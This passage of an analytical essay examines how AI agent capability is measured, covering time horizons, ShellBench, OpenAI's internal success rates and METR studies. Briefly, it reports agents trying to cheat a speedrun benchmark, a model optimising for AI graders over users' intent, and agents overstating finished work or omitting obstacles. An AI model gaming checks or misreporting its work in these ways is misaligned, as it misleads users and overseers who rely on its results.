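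On average, the time humans took on a task did predict how often models succeeded. In the original study, the logarithm of that time accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in success rates. Marcus's objection is stronger for individual tasks, since tasks of the same length differed widely in difficulty. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is an exception to the overall pattern. It uses the prices clients paid, which ought to reflect the hours involved, but OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate. According to the METR note, its author still doesn't know why.

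METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes by letting the line bend. Elsewhere it was close to straight. They say raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain. Their formula also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

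The best models crossed most of the flat stretch, where tasks were all about equally hard, between GPT-4, at four minutes, and o1, at 40. Growth was slower in that period and sped up afterwards, on longer tasks where each further doubling was harder to achieve. The flat stretch therefore doesn't explain the fast growth of recent years. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the models' underlying improvement has sped up more than METR's chart suggests, at least on tasks of this kind and as far as the human times for the longest ones can be trusted.

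Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal units, in the way that one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer. Without equal units, he argues, nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or whether a new model is a big leap. The flat stretch illustrates his point, because equal distances on METR's chart turned out to be unequal steps in difficulty. Even so, METR can still report that agents complete tasks ten times as long as a year ago, but it doesn't follow that they are ten times as capable or can do ten times as much of anybody's job.

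### Whose time?

The horizon also depends on the people METR timed. Witkin calls them an exceedingly small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers, and he thinks METR has been less open about this than about how unrealistic its tasks are. METR does say that most of the people it timed attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's note, the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster, which would shorten the measured task times and lower the horizons.

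A biased sample of testers can make the horizons wrong without changing the doubling time. If the testers were uniformly twice as slow as they should have been, the correct horizons would be half as long as the reported ones, but the doubling time would be the same. That error would still matter to someone deciding whether an agent can do a particular four-hour job. The bias would distort the trend only if it changed with the length of the task. This could happen if, for instance, hired testers lose patience on the third day of a job, and it would be hard to detect with few people per task.

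The difference between newcomers and insiders is larger. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a small number of real changes to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. This fits METR's advice to read its task times as the time a newcomer would need.

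If the same ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would equal 40 minutes to two and a half hours of an insider's work. An accountant who has closed the same books for five years might therefore see an agent struggle with jobs that are quick for her only because she knows the firm.

Familiarity may explain part of the most serious discrepancy critics have found. Naam compared estimates based on METR's 80% horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about agents doing real research inside the companies. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one he derived for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. If insiders work 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, a factor of roughly two to eight remains unexplained. Some of it may come from the estimates, which extend METR's trend with general capability scores instead of measuring the newest models directly. The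 rest would have to come from the work itself, where researchers don't write a full specification before asking for help.

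## Tests on whole assignments and on work without a quick check

Researchers can also test agents on whole client jobs, without cutting the work down so that a program can score it. In October 2025, the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety launched the Remote Labor Index, a collection of projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

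That result applies to the agents of autumn 2025, and it doesn't show why they failed on the projects. Many of the projects call for video, drawings or 3D models. An agent could fail because the work was long, because it couldn't see the fault in its own drawing, or because it saved the result in a file that wouldn't open.

New benchmarks also tend to start with low scores by design. METR (2026) acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. A low first score is therefore poor evidence that models will remain unable to do that kind of work.

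Comparing early and late scores on the same benchmark can mislead too. OSWorld 2.0, which appeared in June 2026, tests agents on desktop computer work. One published score, 20.6 percent, counts only tasks the agent completed in full. A later score, 72.6 percent, includes partial credit. An agent could score 72.6 percent by finishing nearly three-quarters of the tasks and making no progress on the rest, or by doing most of every task and finishing none.

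The agent that finished 20.6 percent of the tasks could even be the better one. Suppose every task has eight parts, and an agent has the same independent chance of getting each part right. To finish 20.6 percent of the tasks, it would have to get 82 percent of the parts right, which would be its score with partial credit.

Neither partial credit nor all-or-nothing scoring suits all work. A client can use 73 translated pages out of 100, but a payment fails if the right amount goes to the wrong account.

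### A hundred everyday requests

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter standard to 100 everyday tasks, such as arranging an appointment or sorting out a bill. They grouped more than 10 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share by similarity, then asked developers to build tasks around the common types. Half of the requests have 43 words or fewer. The agent works with emails, calendars, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages, a median of 188 files per task. Many are irrelevant, and some are out of date or contain phishing.

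For 90 of the tasks, an AI judge checks the agent's work against a rubric with a median of 7.5 criteria. Some criteria concern correctness. Others concern what Koc and colleagues call safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. The attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. (Programs score the other ten tasks.)

In November 2026, Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each. They collected 53,100 attempts, 531 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 percent of its attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9 percent, and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4 percent. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8 percent.

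These jobs are short for an agent, with a median run of 1.3 minutes in the fastest harness and 2.9 minutes in the slowest. Extra thinking didn't help the leading models much. Astra passed 60.1 percent of attempts at its lowest effort and 64.3 percent at its highest, although Claude Sonnet 5.5, a weaker model, gained 19 points.

As on the accounting tasks, the choice of harness made little difference on average, with the five harness averages ranging from 42.9 to 45.2 percent. But a few pairings of model and harness worked badly. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0 percent of attempts in a harness called Pi, but only 38.1 percent in Claude Code. It failed every criterion in about one in five of its Claude Code runs, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that it left no files. A user might blame such a failure on the model's reasoning when the model had not delivered its answer.

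When an attempt must meet every criterion to pass, a small failure rate on each one can produce a large failure rate overall. With eight criteria, an agent that met each one 94.3 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass 62.5 percent of attempts, the same share as Astra. The effect grows with the length of the rubric. Koc and colleagues mention another benchmark, MKA, which has 14,284 criteria of differing weights for 200 tasks, or about 71 per task. By the same calculation, an agent that met each criterion 99 percent of the time would fully satisfy an eight-item rubric 92 percent of the time and a 71-item rubric 49 percent of the time.

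### The right restaurant and a failing grade

In one ShellBench task, the agent must choose a single restaurant where Zainab and three friends can have dinner after work. It must write a short note that names the restaurant, rules out restaurants that almost qualify, and lists the exact files that support the decision on budget and timing.

The answer depends on details in several of the 180 files. Zainab leaves work in Shoreditch at 6:20 and has to be back online by 8:45. Priya can't eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, and Nathan can't eat sesame. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but a private party has booked it, according to an email from that afternoon. Baan Thai's free table is at the more distant of its two branches. Cicoria costs £38 a head, but a 13.5 percent service charge raises that to about £43, and the group usually spends in the high £30s. That leaves Kesar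 Kitchen, which has confirmed a table for four at 7:15 and noted both allergies.

Agents chose Kesar Kitchen in 522 of 531 attempts (98 percent), but only 152 attempts (29 percent) passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent did not name all five files the rubric requires: the group chat, Zainab's travel calendar, a list of past restaurant bills, the booking confirmation and the voucher list. An agent that named only four would fail, as would one that sent the party to a closed restaurant.

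The criterion has a basis, since the user asked for the files and an answer with its sources attached takes much less time to check. But the user didn't specify how many files count as decisive, and someone who only wanted dinner would have been happy with nearly all of these answers.

A lack of ability also doesn't seem to explain the missing file names. GPT-6.1 Sol failed only this criterion in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness, but in one of nine in OpenClaw. The model was the same, so the harness's instructions or tools probably affected how fully it reported its sources.

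### What agents still get wrong under a looser rubric

The dinner task is an extreme case. Koc and colleagues rescored the whole benchmark without the criteria on naming sources, and Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. When they also removed the criteria on outdated information, it rose to 74.7 percent. Weaker models gained more. GPT-6 Luna's pass rate, for example, rose from 18.8 to 38.4 percent.

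Removing the criteria on outdated information is harder to justify, because an assistant that plans an evening around last month's opening hours has made a real mistake. Even with both kinds of criteria removed, the best model failed a quarter of its attempts.

Some of those failures would cost money. In one task, the agent has to reconcile freight charges, and in 40 percent of attempts across all the models, it recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. The task resembles invoice matching, which AI handles well when someone supplies the right three documents. The final comparison may be just as easy in ShellBench, but the agent first has to work out for itself which records are duplicates and which charges belong to the following month.

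Other failures involve obligations beyond the main request. In one task, the plan must keep a child's school pickup covered, and 79.5 percent of attempts failed that criterion. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup also fails, so many agents may have overlooked it rather than proposed a plan that conflicts with it. In another task, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose a time for a clinic appointment but must not reveal the entry in its reply to the clinic.

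Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9 percent failed a safety criterion. A user who checked only whether the answer was right would have missed a problem in about one in ten of these attempts. Some of the safety criteria partly test whether an answer is complete, so this share doesn't directly measure harm.

Few of these mistakes seem to come from errors building up over a long job. The agent had access to the relevant facts and typically finished within minutes. It had trouble deciding which of two conflicting records to trust and noticing a requirement that the request didn't state.

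### Three attempts at the same task

Koc and colleagues also measured how consistently agents passed tasks. Astra's single-attempt pass rate (pass@1) was 62.5 percent. It passed 75.1 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 48.8 percent all three times (pass^3).

If Astra had the same 62.5 percent chance on every task, and each attempt were independent, the other two scores would be:

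pass@3 = 1 − (1 − 0.625)³ = 94.7%

pass^3 = 0.625³ = 24.4%

Astra's three attempts at a task usually had the same result. It passed all three on about half the tasks, failed all three on about a quarter, and had mixed results on only 26 percent. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, 70 percent would have had mixed results.

The three scores can also be used to calculate Astra's chance of passing a task it has already attempted. That chance is 86 percent if it passed the previous attempt and only 23 percent if it failed. Much of its unreliability is therefore concentrated in particular tasks, as in METR's data, where repeated runs usually had the same outcome.

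Other models follow the same pattern:

| Model | Passed a single attempt | Passed all three attempts | Expected if every task had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

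This makes repetition much less useful than it was for the disk puzzle. Astra's pass@3 of 75.1 percent helps only a user who can tell which of the three answers is right, and checking them may take as long as finding the restaurant. A user who doesn't check might accept the answer most attempts agree on. Astra passed at least two of three attempts in about 64 percent of cases, barely more than its score on a single attempt.

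Repeated failures on the same task don't always come from a missing skill, though. The task may have an unreasonable criterion. Many agents fail the dinner task, for example, even though they chose the right restaurant.

### An AI model as the judge

GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks, even though it was one of the 12 models tested. Koc and colleagues checked its decisions by asking people to grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing its verdicts. Their grades matched the model's on 89.9 percent of 278 decisions. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so one in five of the sampled fails was too harsh.

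People can agree with nine out of ten grades on individual criteria and still disagree much more often about whole tasks. If they confirm each pass 94 percent of the time, and disagreements are independent, they would confirm all eight passes on an eight-item rubric only about 61 percent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because disagreements tend to cluster on the few vaguely worded criteria. People would also pass some criteria that were marked as failed, which would turn some failed attempts into passes. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole submissions, so the net effect on the scores is uncertain.

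The judge was also not fully consistent. When Koc and colleagues had automated judges grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Some of Astra's mixed results must therefore come from the grading. Without that inconsistency, there would probably be even more tasks that Astra always passes or always fails.

An AI judge also gives models a new way to score well without serving the user. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than any model in ShellBench, seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is his impression from using the model and reading other people's reactions, and it doesn't show that the earlier Astra gained an advantage on ShellBench. But the judge comes from the same company as two of the three leading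 models, so it isn't ideal for ruling out such an advantage.

### Code that passes and code that a project can use

Most software benchmarks use a program to score the work, which is at least consistent. In August 2025, METR measured what such scoring can miss by testing an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests about 38 percent of the time, but when people reviewed the code, they found none that the projects could merge (add to their shared code) without further work. The agent had often solved the central problem but left faults in test coverage, documentation or formatting, or written code that would be hard to maintain.

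These faults matter to a project because other people have to check the work and build on it later, which is also why naming sources matters in the dinner task. But an agent with a merge rate of zero can still be useful, since a working solution with poor documentation saves a programmer some time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model, and an agent could learn to run a formatting tool without getting any better at design.

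The standard for a research paper is less definite than the standard for code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The researchers repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

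Engineering can be the longest part of such a project, and the agents got through it. They fell short on the part that no program could score, which is consistent with judgement being a bigger obstacle than length, but two cases can't establish much. The judges had worked on the same questions, so they knew the subject unusually well and may have favoured their own approach. Good conferences also reject most submissions, so it would help to know how the same judges would have rated a capable researcher who was new to the question.

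### Designing tests and judging arguments

METR added its own tests of judgement in November 2026, which Kinniment and colleagues published alongside the week-long time horizons. Newsroom America describes two of these tests in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful, but they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than real usefulness, which would mean that the models improved noticeably over the year but still fell short of useful work.

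Designing a good evaluation is hard because it has to measure something important, resist cheating, and separate models that existing tests can't. The designer can't quickly find out whether an idea works, because somebody has to build the test and run it first. It also helps to know which ideas METR has already tried and dropped. An outside expert without that history might disappoint METR's staff too, so the AI's result would be easier to interpret alongside a score for such experts.

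In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This result is more informative about the cause of the gap, because scoring an argument is a short job with very little output and no long chain of actions, and the argument is there to read. It is a discrete task by most of the properties that separate an invoice from a monthly close, except that nobody can quickly check the answer.

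That makes length an unlikely explanation. A lack of training on such work is more plausible, since developers find it hard to reward a model for answers that no program can score. The scoring method may also be a problem. If philosophers' opinions determine the correct score for an argument, a model could lose points because its answers don't match their tastes, as well as for missing a flaw. People with the same philosophical education as the graders would have an advantage.

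Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, and he welcomed the more creative tests. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Researchers can calculate a doubling time from time horizons, but not from ratings such as "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar".

### A contest with a stopwatch

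A different METR study from 2026 used an objective score but required agents to produce something new. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

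To find out how much money an agent could usefully spend on such work, METR compared the improvements that an agent and people each achieved with the same budget. An agent usually finds cheap gains quickly and then slows down. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people catch up with the agent, and beyond it they achieve more for the same money.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and used a model to estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, each 1 percent gain costs about $2,500, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

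The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR estimates that humans would gain about 4 percent for $10,000. Training takes under two minutes, so a 1 percent gain saves only about a second.

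Speedrun results are quick to check because anyone can time a training run and the contest's rules state the goal exactly. The agents still fell behind people once the budget grew, so the lack of a quick check can't fully explain weak results in research. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An agent doing the same work needs to keep producing new ideas, judge when to drop one, and test carefully enough to tell a one-second gain from noise.

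About 70 percent of its ideas were in principle usable by the project, according to the contest's maintainer. He called one of GPT-5.5's optimisations the "coolest one", but considered most of the others to be small adjustments of settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. Scoring by time makes progress easy to measure, but agents can exploit it.

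Volunteers had already found the easier improvements, which left the agents with harder ones. The agents also worked alone, whereas researchers usually decide when to use an agent and which of its ideas to pursue. METR thinks people and agents together could in theory do better than either working alone, though its earlier studies sometimes found that people did worse with AI than without it. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which all came out after the models in the study. Newer models may well have longer expenditure horizons.

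### Judgement, context or strict grading?

Strict grading explains part of the gap, though duplicate freight payments and clashing appointments are errors by any standard. On ShellBench, Astra failed 37.5 percent of its attempts under the full rubric and 25.3 percent without the contestable criteria on sources and outdated information. By this rough estimate, those criteria account for at most a third of its failures. The remaining criteria may also have faults, and the judge's mistakes could raise or lower the figure.

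When only a few experts grade the work, it is harder to tell how much the result depends on the work and how much on the graders. METR's staff judged designs for their own field, and the NeurIPS authors judged answers to their own questions. Neither result distinguishes poor work from work that a different expert would have accepted. Blind grading by several people would help, especially if the AI's work were mixed with work by human newcomers.

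Missing context may well explain failures where an organisation has unwritten standards. Maintainers know how they want their project's code written, and METR knows which evaluations it needs. Missing context doesn't explain failures on ShellBench as well, because its designers put the relevant facts in the folder. An agent can fail because it never opened the right file, or because it read two conflicting files and relied on the wrong one. More background material would help little with either problem and could make the right file harder to find.

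Context and judgement also overlap in practice. Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. A person who had worked with that user for a year would know more about what the user wants, but even a stranger can often tell from two sentences that a dinner note shouldn't quote a friend's private message. Most agents can too, since the models in ShellBench met individual safety criteria 94 percent of the time. But one assignment may contain several such decisions, and a single bad one can spoil it.

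The scoring of philosophical arguments is the best evidence that agents lack judgement, because the work is short and needs little private information. The speedrun is evidence that agents can also lack good ideas, even when their work can be checked by timing it. Each is a single test, and the results probably depend on which models METR used. Still, both suggest that a lack of information is not the only reason agents fail at open-ended work.

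Koc and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers grade complete submissions and record how much checking and fixing each one needed before it was usable. This record would show whether an agent saves any time. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes, and an agent does it correctly 62.5 percent of the time. If the person has to check every answer and redo the bad ones from scratch, delegating saves time only if each check takes less than about 19 minutes. Checking the restaurant note, with its sources listed, might take three minutes, but checking a design for a new evaluation could take longer than writing one.

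## What records of agents at work show

OpenAI's researchers delegate work to agents all day, and the sessions are logged. This work wasn't designed as a test, so some requests are ambiguous, some may be impossible, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* used the logs to estimate how often agents do what researchers ask.

### From a log to a success rate

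OpenAI sorts the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need to do them. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that can investigate a session before giving a verdict, judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI counts only tasks whose outcome it can find and leaves out cases where the verdict is uncertain. Its chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

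These rules probably favour checkable work, because a program that crashed leaves a clear outcome and advice about which experiment to try next may not. Leaving out uncertain cases can also shift the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier can't decide on 20 of 100 tasks, and the agent succeeded on about 37 of the other 80 (46 percent). The true number of successes among all 100 could be anywhere from 37 to 57.

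OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the logs cover a good deal of engineering and support work.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of guidance. In over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person intervened at least once. Some of those interventions may have rescued a failing run, while others may have answered a question that a new employee would also have asked.

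In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Doubling the length also lowered their success rate less than a constant failure rate would predict. At a constant failure rate, an agent that completes 46 percent of tasks at one length would complete about 21 percent at twice that length, but OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent.

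Success varied more between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Completed by the agent alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
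| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run watches incoming measurements and reports anything unusual. The goal is clear, feedback comes quickly, and the agent doesn't have to change the system. Code that delivers a model's answers to users has to work with a lot of existing software, and some faults may appear only under heavy use. Building a training environment requires judgement about what to reward.

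The best and worst kinds of work differ by 54 percentage points, while the two length groups differ by 11 points in October. Length could still explain part of the larger gap, since checking a training run may take a person minutes and a piece of serving code may take days. The ranking also doesn't match how hard the work sounds. For example, launching a run seems routine, but one wrong setting can spoil it.

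Success rates vary by a similar amount across broader categories. From August to October, they were 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), that means Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. OpenAI's 46 percent is a share of attempts that succeeded, while Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of work, so the two figures don't show which company's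 agents are better.

### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

The same logs can make agents look much weaker. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculated the length of task at which agents inside these companies succeed 80 percent of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, which had published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

His benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, at about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. He extrapolated them from the models METR had tested, whose 80% time horizon roughly doubled with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many test results. A five-point error in a model's score would change the estimate only by a factor of two, so errors in the index are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

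Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. Google published figures for only one period, so its chart can't show a trend.

The choice of 80 percent makes a large difference. METR's type of curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges. It gives these horizons:

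| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent benchmark estimates of around four months. The 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half to double. Agents could be improving quickly on long tasks while still failing many short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because the published rates begin at two hours, and these figures extend the curve far below that. October's figure happens to match Naam's, although he had adjusted his upwards.

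At a 50% success rate, the gap to the benchmarks is also smaller. METR's latest benchmark horizon is about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 18 times as long as the two hours and 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's records. That ratio is at the top of the range METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times, so familiarity with the work could just about explain the whole difference. But familiarity explains none of it if OpenAI's classifier estimated times for a capable newcomer rather than an insider.

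In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites the chart against a critic who had extrapolated several measures of AI progress to predict very rapid change. The chart is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can safely delegate, but weaker evidence that progress is slow, because how slow it looks depends so much on the success rate chosen.

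### Requests that no agent could satisfy

Benchmark designers try to remove ambiguous or impossible tasks, but researchers don't screen their daily requests this way, and they may abandon one because they have lost interest in the experiment. If 20 percent of requests can't succeed for such reasons, a perfect agent would score only 80 percent, even on tasks that take a few minutes.

Correcting for these requests changes the 80% horizon a great deal. The table shows the correction applied to OpenAI's October rates, using the same type of curve as before.

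| Share of requests that can't succeed | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 3 h 1 min | 26 min |
| 20% | 4 h 8 min | 44 min |

The benchmark-based estimate of nine hours is still 12 times as long as 44 minutes. Naam arrived at 16 minutes after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agent's tools, and he says uncertainty about these adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much. Ambiguity therefore probably explains part of the gap but not most of it.

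It is also debatable whether an ambiguous request excuses a failure. A colleague who doesn't understand a request can ask what it means, and asking is part of the job. Leaving vague requests out makes sense when comparing raw ability, but a manager deciding what to delegate would want them counted.

METR measured how often people succeeded on its tasks, but OpenAI's published rates cover only agents. Researchers presumably also misunderstand each other's requests and sometimes hand back code that doesn't work. An agent's 46 percent would be easier to interpret if OpenAI had also published how often experienced colleagues completed the same requests as intended.

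### Mistakes in the grading

An automatic grader can also distort the results, even if it is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. Suppose it misjudges 10 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures. If the agent's true success rate is *s*, the rate in the records is:

recorded rate = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

A recorded rate of 46 percent then corresponds to a true rate of 45 percent, so errors in the middle of the range almost cancel out. But an agent has to succeed 87.5 percent of the time to be recorded at 80 percent, so its 80% horizon would look shorter in the records than it is. A recorded 25 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 19 percent, so the true rate for serving code would be lower than the published figure.

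Grading errors may also favour the agent. TechRadar's account of the November report notes that agents often describe work as finished when it needs substantial correction. A grader that relied on the agent's description could mark failed work as successful. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI had used the models internally before releasing them in November, but their share of the October sessions isn't known.

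OpenAI requires each task to have a findable outcome, which gives some protection against grading errors because the grader can compare the agent's report with what happened. But code can run without being good enough to keep. An audit of a few hundred sessions by people who know the projects would show how large the grading errors are and whether they overstate or understate the agents' success. It would be especially useful for short tasks, where a few wrong verdicts can change the 80% horizon a lot.

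### Changes in what people delegate

Researchers change what they ask agents to do as the agents improve. OpenAI itself warned that this change may explain part of the rise in success, according to Infobae.

The effect could be large. Suppose agents always complete 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving-code tasks. If researchers delegated only serving-code tasks, the average completion rate would be 25 percent. If monitoring tasks grew to 39 percent of requests, the average would rise to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. That increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

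There is some evidence of such a shift. In September, OpenAI classified what its agents wrote by type of work and found that technical help and monitoring had grown notably since January. Those two types had the highest success rates in the November report. Grouping tasks by length wouldn't remove the problem, because an easy task and a hard one can take a person equally long.

But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work, which would lower the success rate. Suppose agents' success rate on the kind of work they received in March rose from 23 to 60 percent by October, but half of October's requests were harder and agents completed 32 percent of those. Their overall success rate would be 46 percent, and much of the improvement would not appear in the records. The published figures don't show which effect was stronger.

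OpenAI could separate them by publishing success rates for each kind of work in both months, or by running its October agents on a sample of March's requests. The second method would need copies of the code and files as they stood in March. It would also show whether Naam's slow growth at 80 percent comes from the agents or from the requests.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some very long projects avoid most of these difficulties. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described the use of AI to port Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. A programmer who translated 200 lines every working day would need more than ten years.

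The project was large, but it could be divided into small units that a program could check. The old version of Bun defined what the new one had to do. An agent could translate one part at a time, using the original as a reference, and it didn't need to remember how another agent had translated a part the week before. Where two parts had to work together, the old code showed what each had to provide to the other.

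The translation was also easy to check. Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects many kinds of mistakes before the program runs. Bun's developers had written tests in JavaScript and TypeScript that check what Bun does, so they can run on a version written in any language. If a translated part failed, the developers could try again, because the old version still worked.

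These checks matter because even a low error rate adds up over many units of work. Suppose an agent has to translate 1,071 units of 500 lines each and gets each one right 99 percent of the time. Without checks, it would have about a one in 47,000 chance of translating every unit correctly. If checks caught 99 percent of its errors and the agent redid those units, the chance would be about 90 percent. The checks would improve the result more than any improvement in the model that a user could notice on a single file.

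Tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, so a successful port may still contain new bugs. Anthropic sells coding agents and has owned Bun since December 2025, so it has an interest in the project looking good. Even so, the port is strong evidence that a task's size doesn't stop agents when its other properties are favourable.

Google describes similar projects in which its agents are helping to move software from C and C++ to Rust, according to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*. The projects range from libraries with tens of thousands of lines to more than 800,000 lines for Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. The code goes through automated and human audits, tests in simulated machines and further verification before it is used. These are Google's own claims, and they describe agents helping with migrations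 rather than completing them.

Agents can port hundreds of thousands of lines of demanding software, but OpenAI's agents complete only 25 percent of tasks in serving code. New serving code has no earlier version to compare with, and somebody has to decide what it should do and how fast it needs to be. In a port, nearly all of those decisions have already been made.

People can make other projects more like a port by writing the tests first and agreeing on how the parts will fit together, but this preparation is often a large share of the work.

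### Faster coding and finished software

Working software still has to pass review and reach its users. Unlike success rates on single tasks, trials and output records can show whether agents speed up the whole process.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 percent.

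The trial was a hard test for the AI tools because the developers had background knowledge that the tools lacked, and their projects had high standards. The tools also dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the performance of agents that can now work for hours without help.

METR's February 2026 update on a follow-up trial reported better results. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both margins of error included a small slowdown. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

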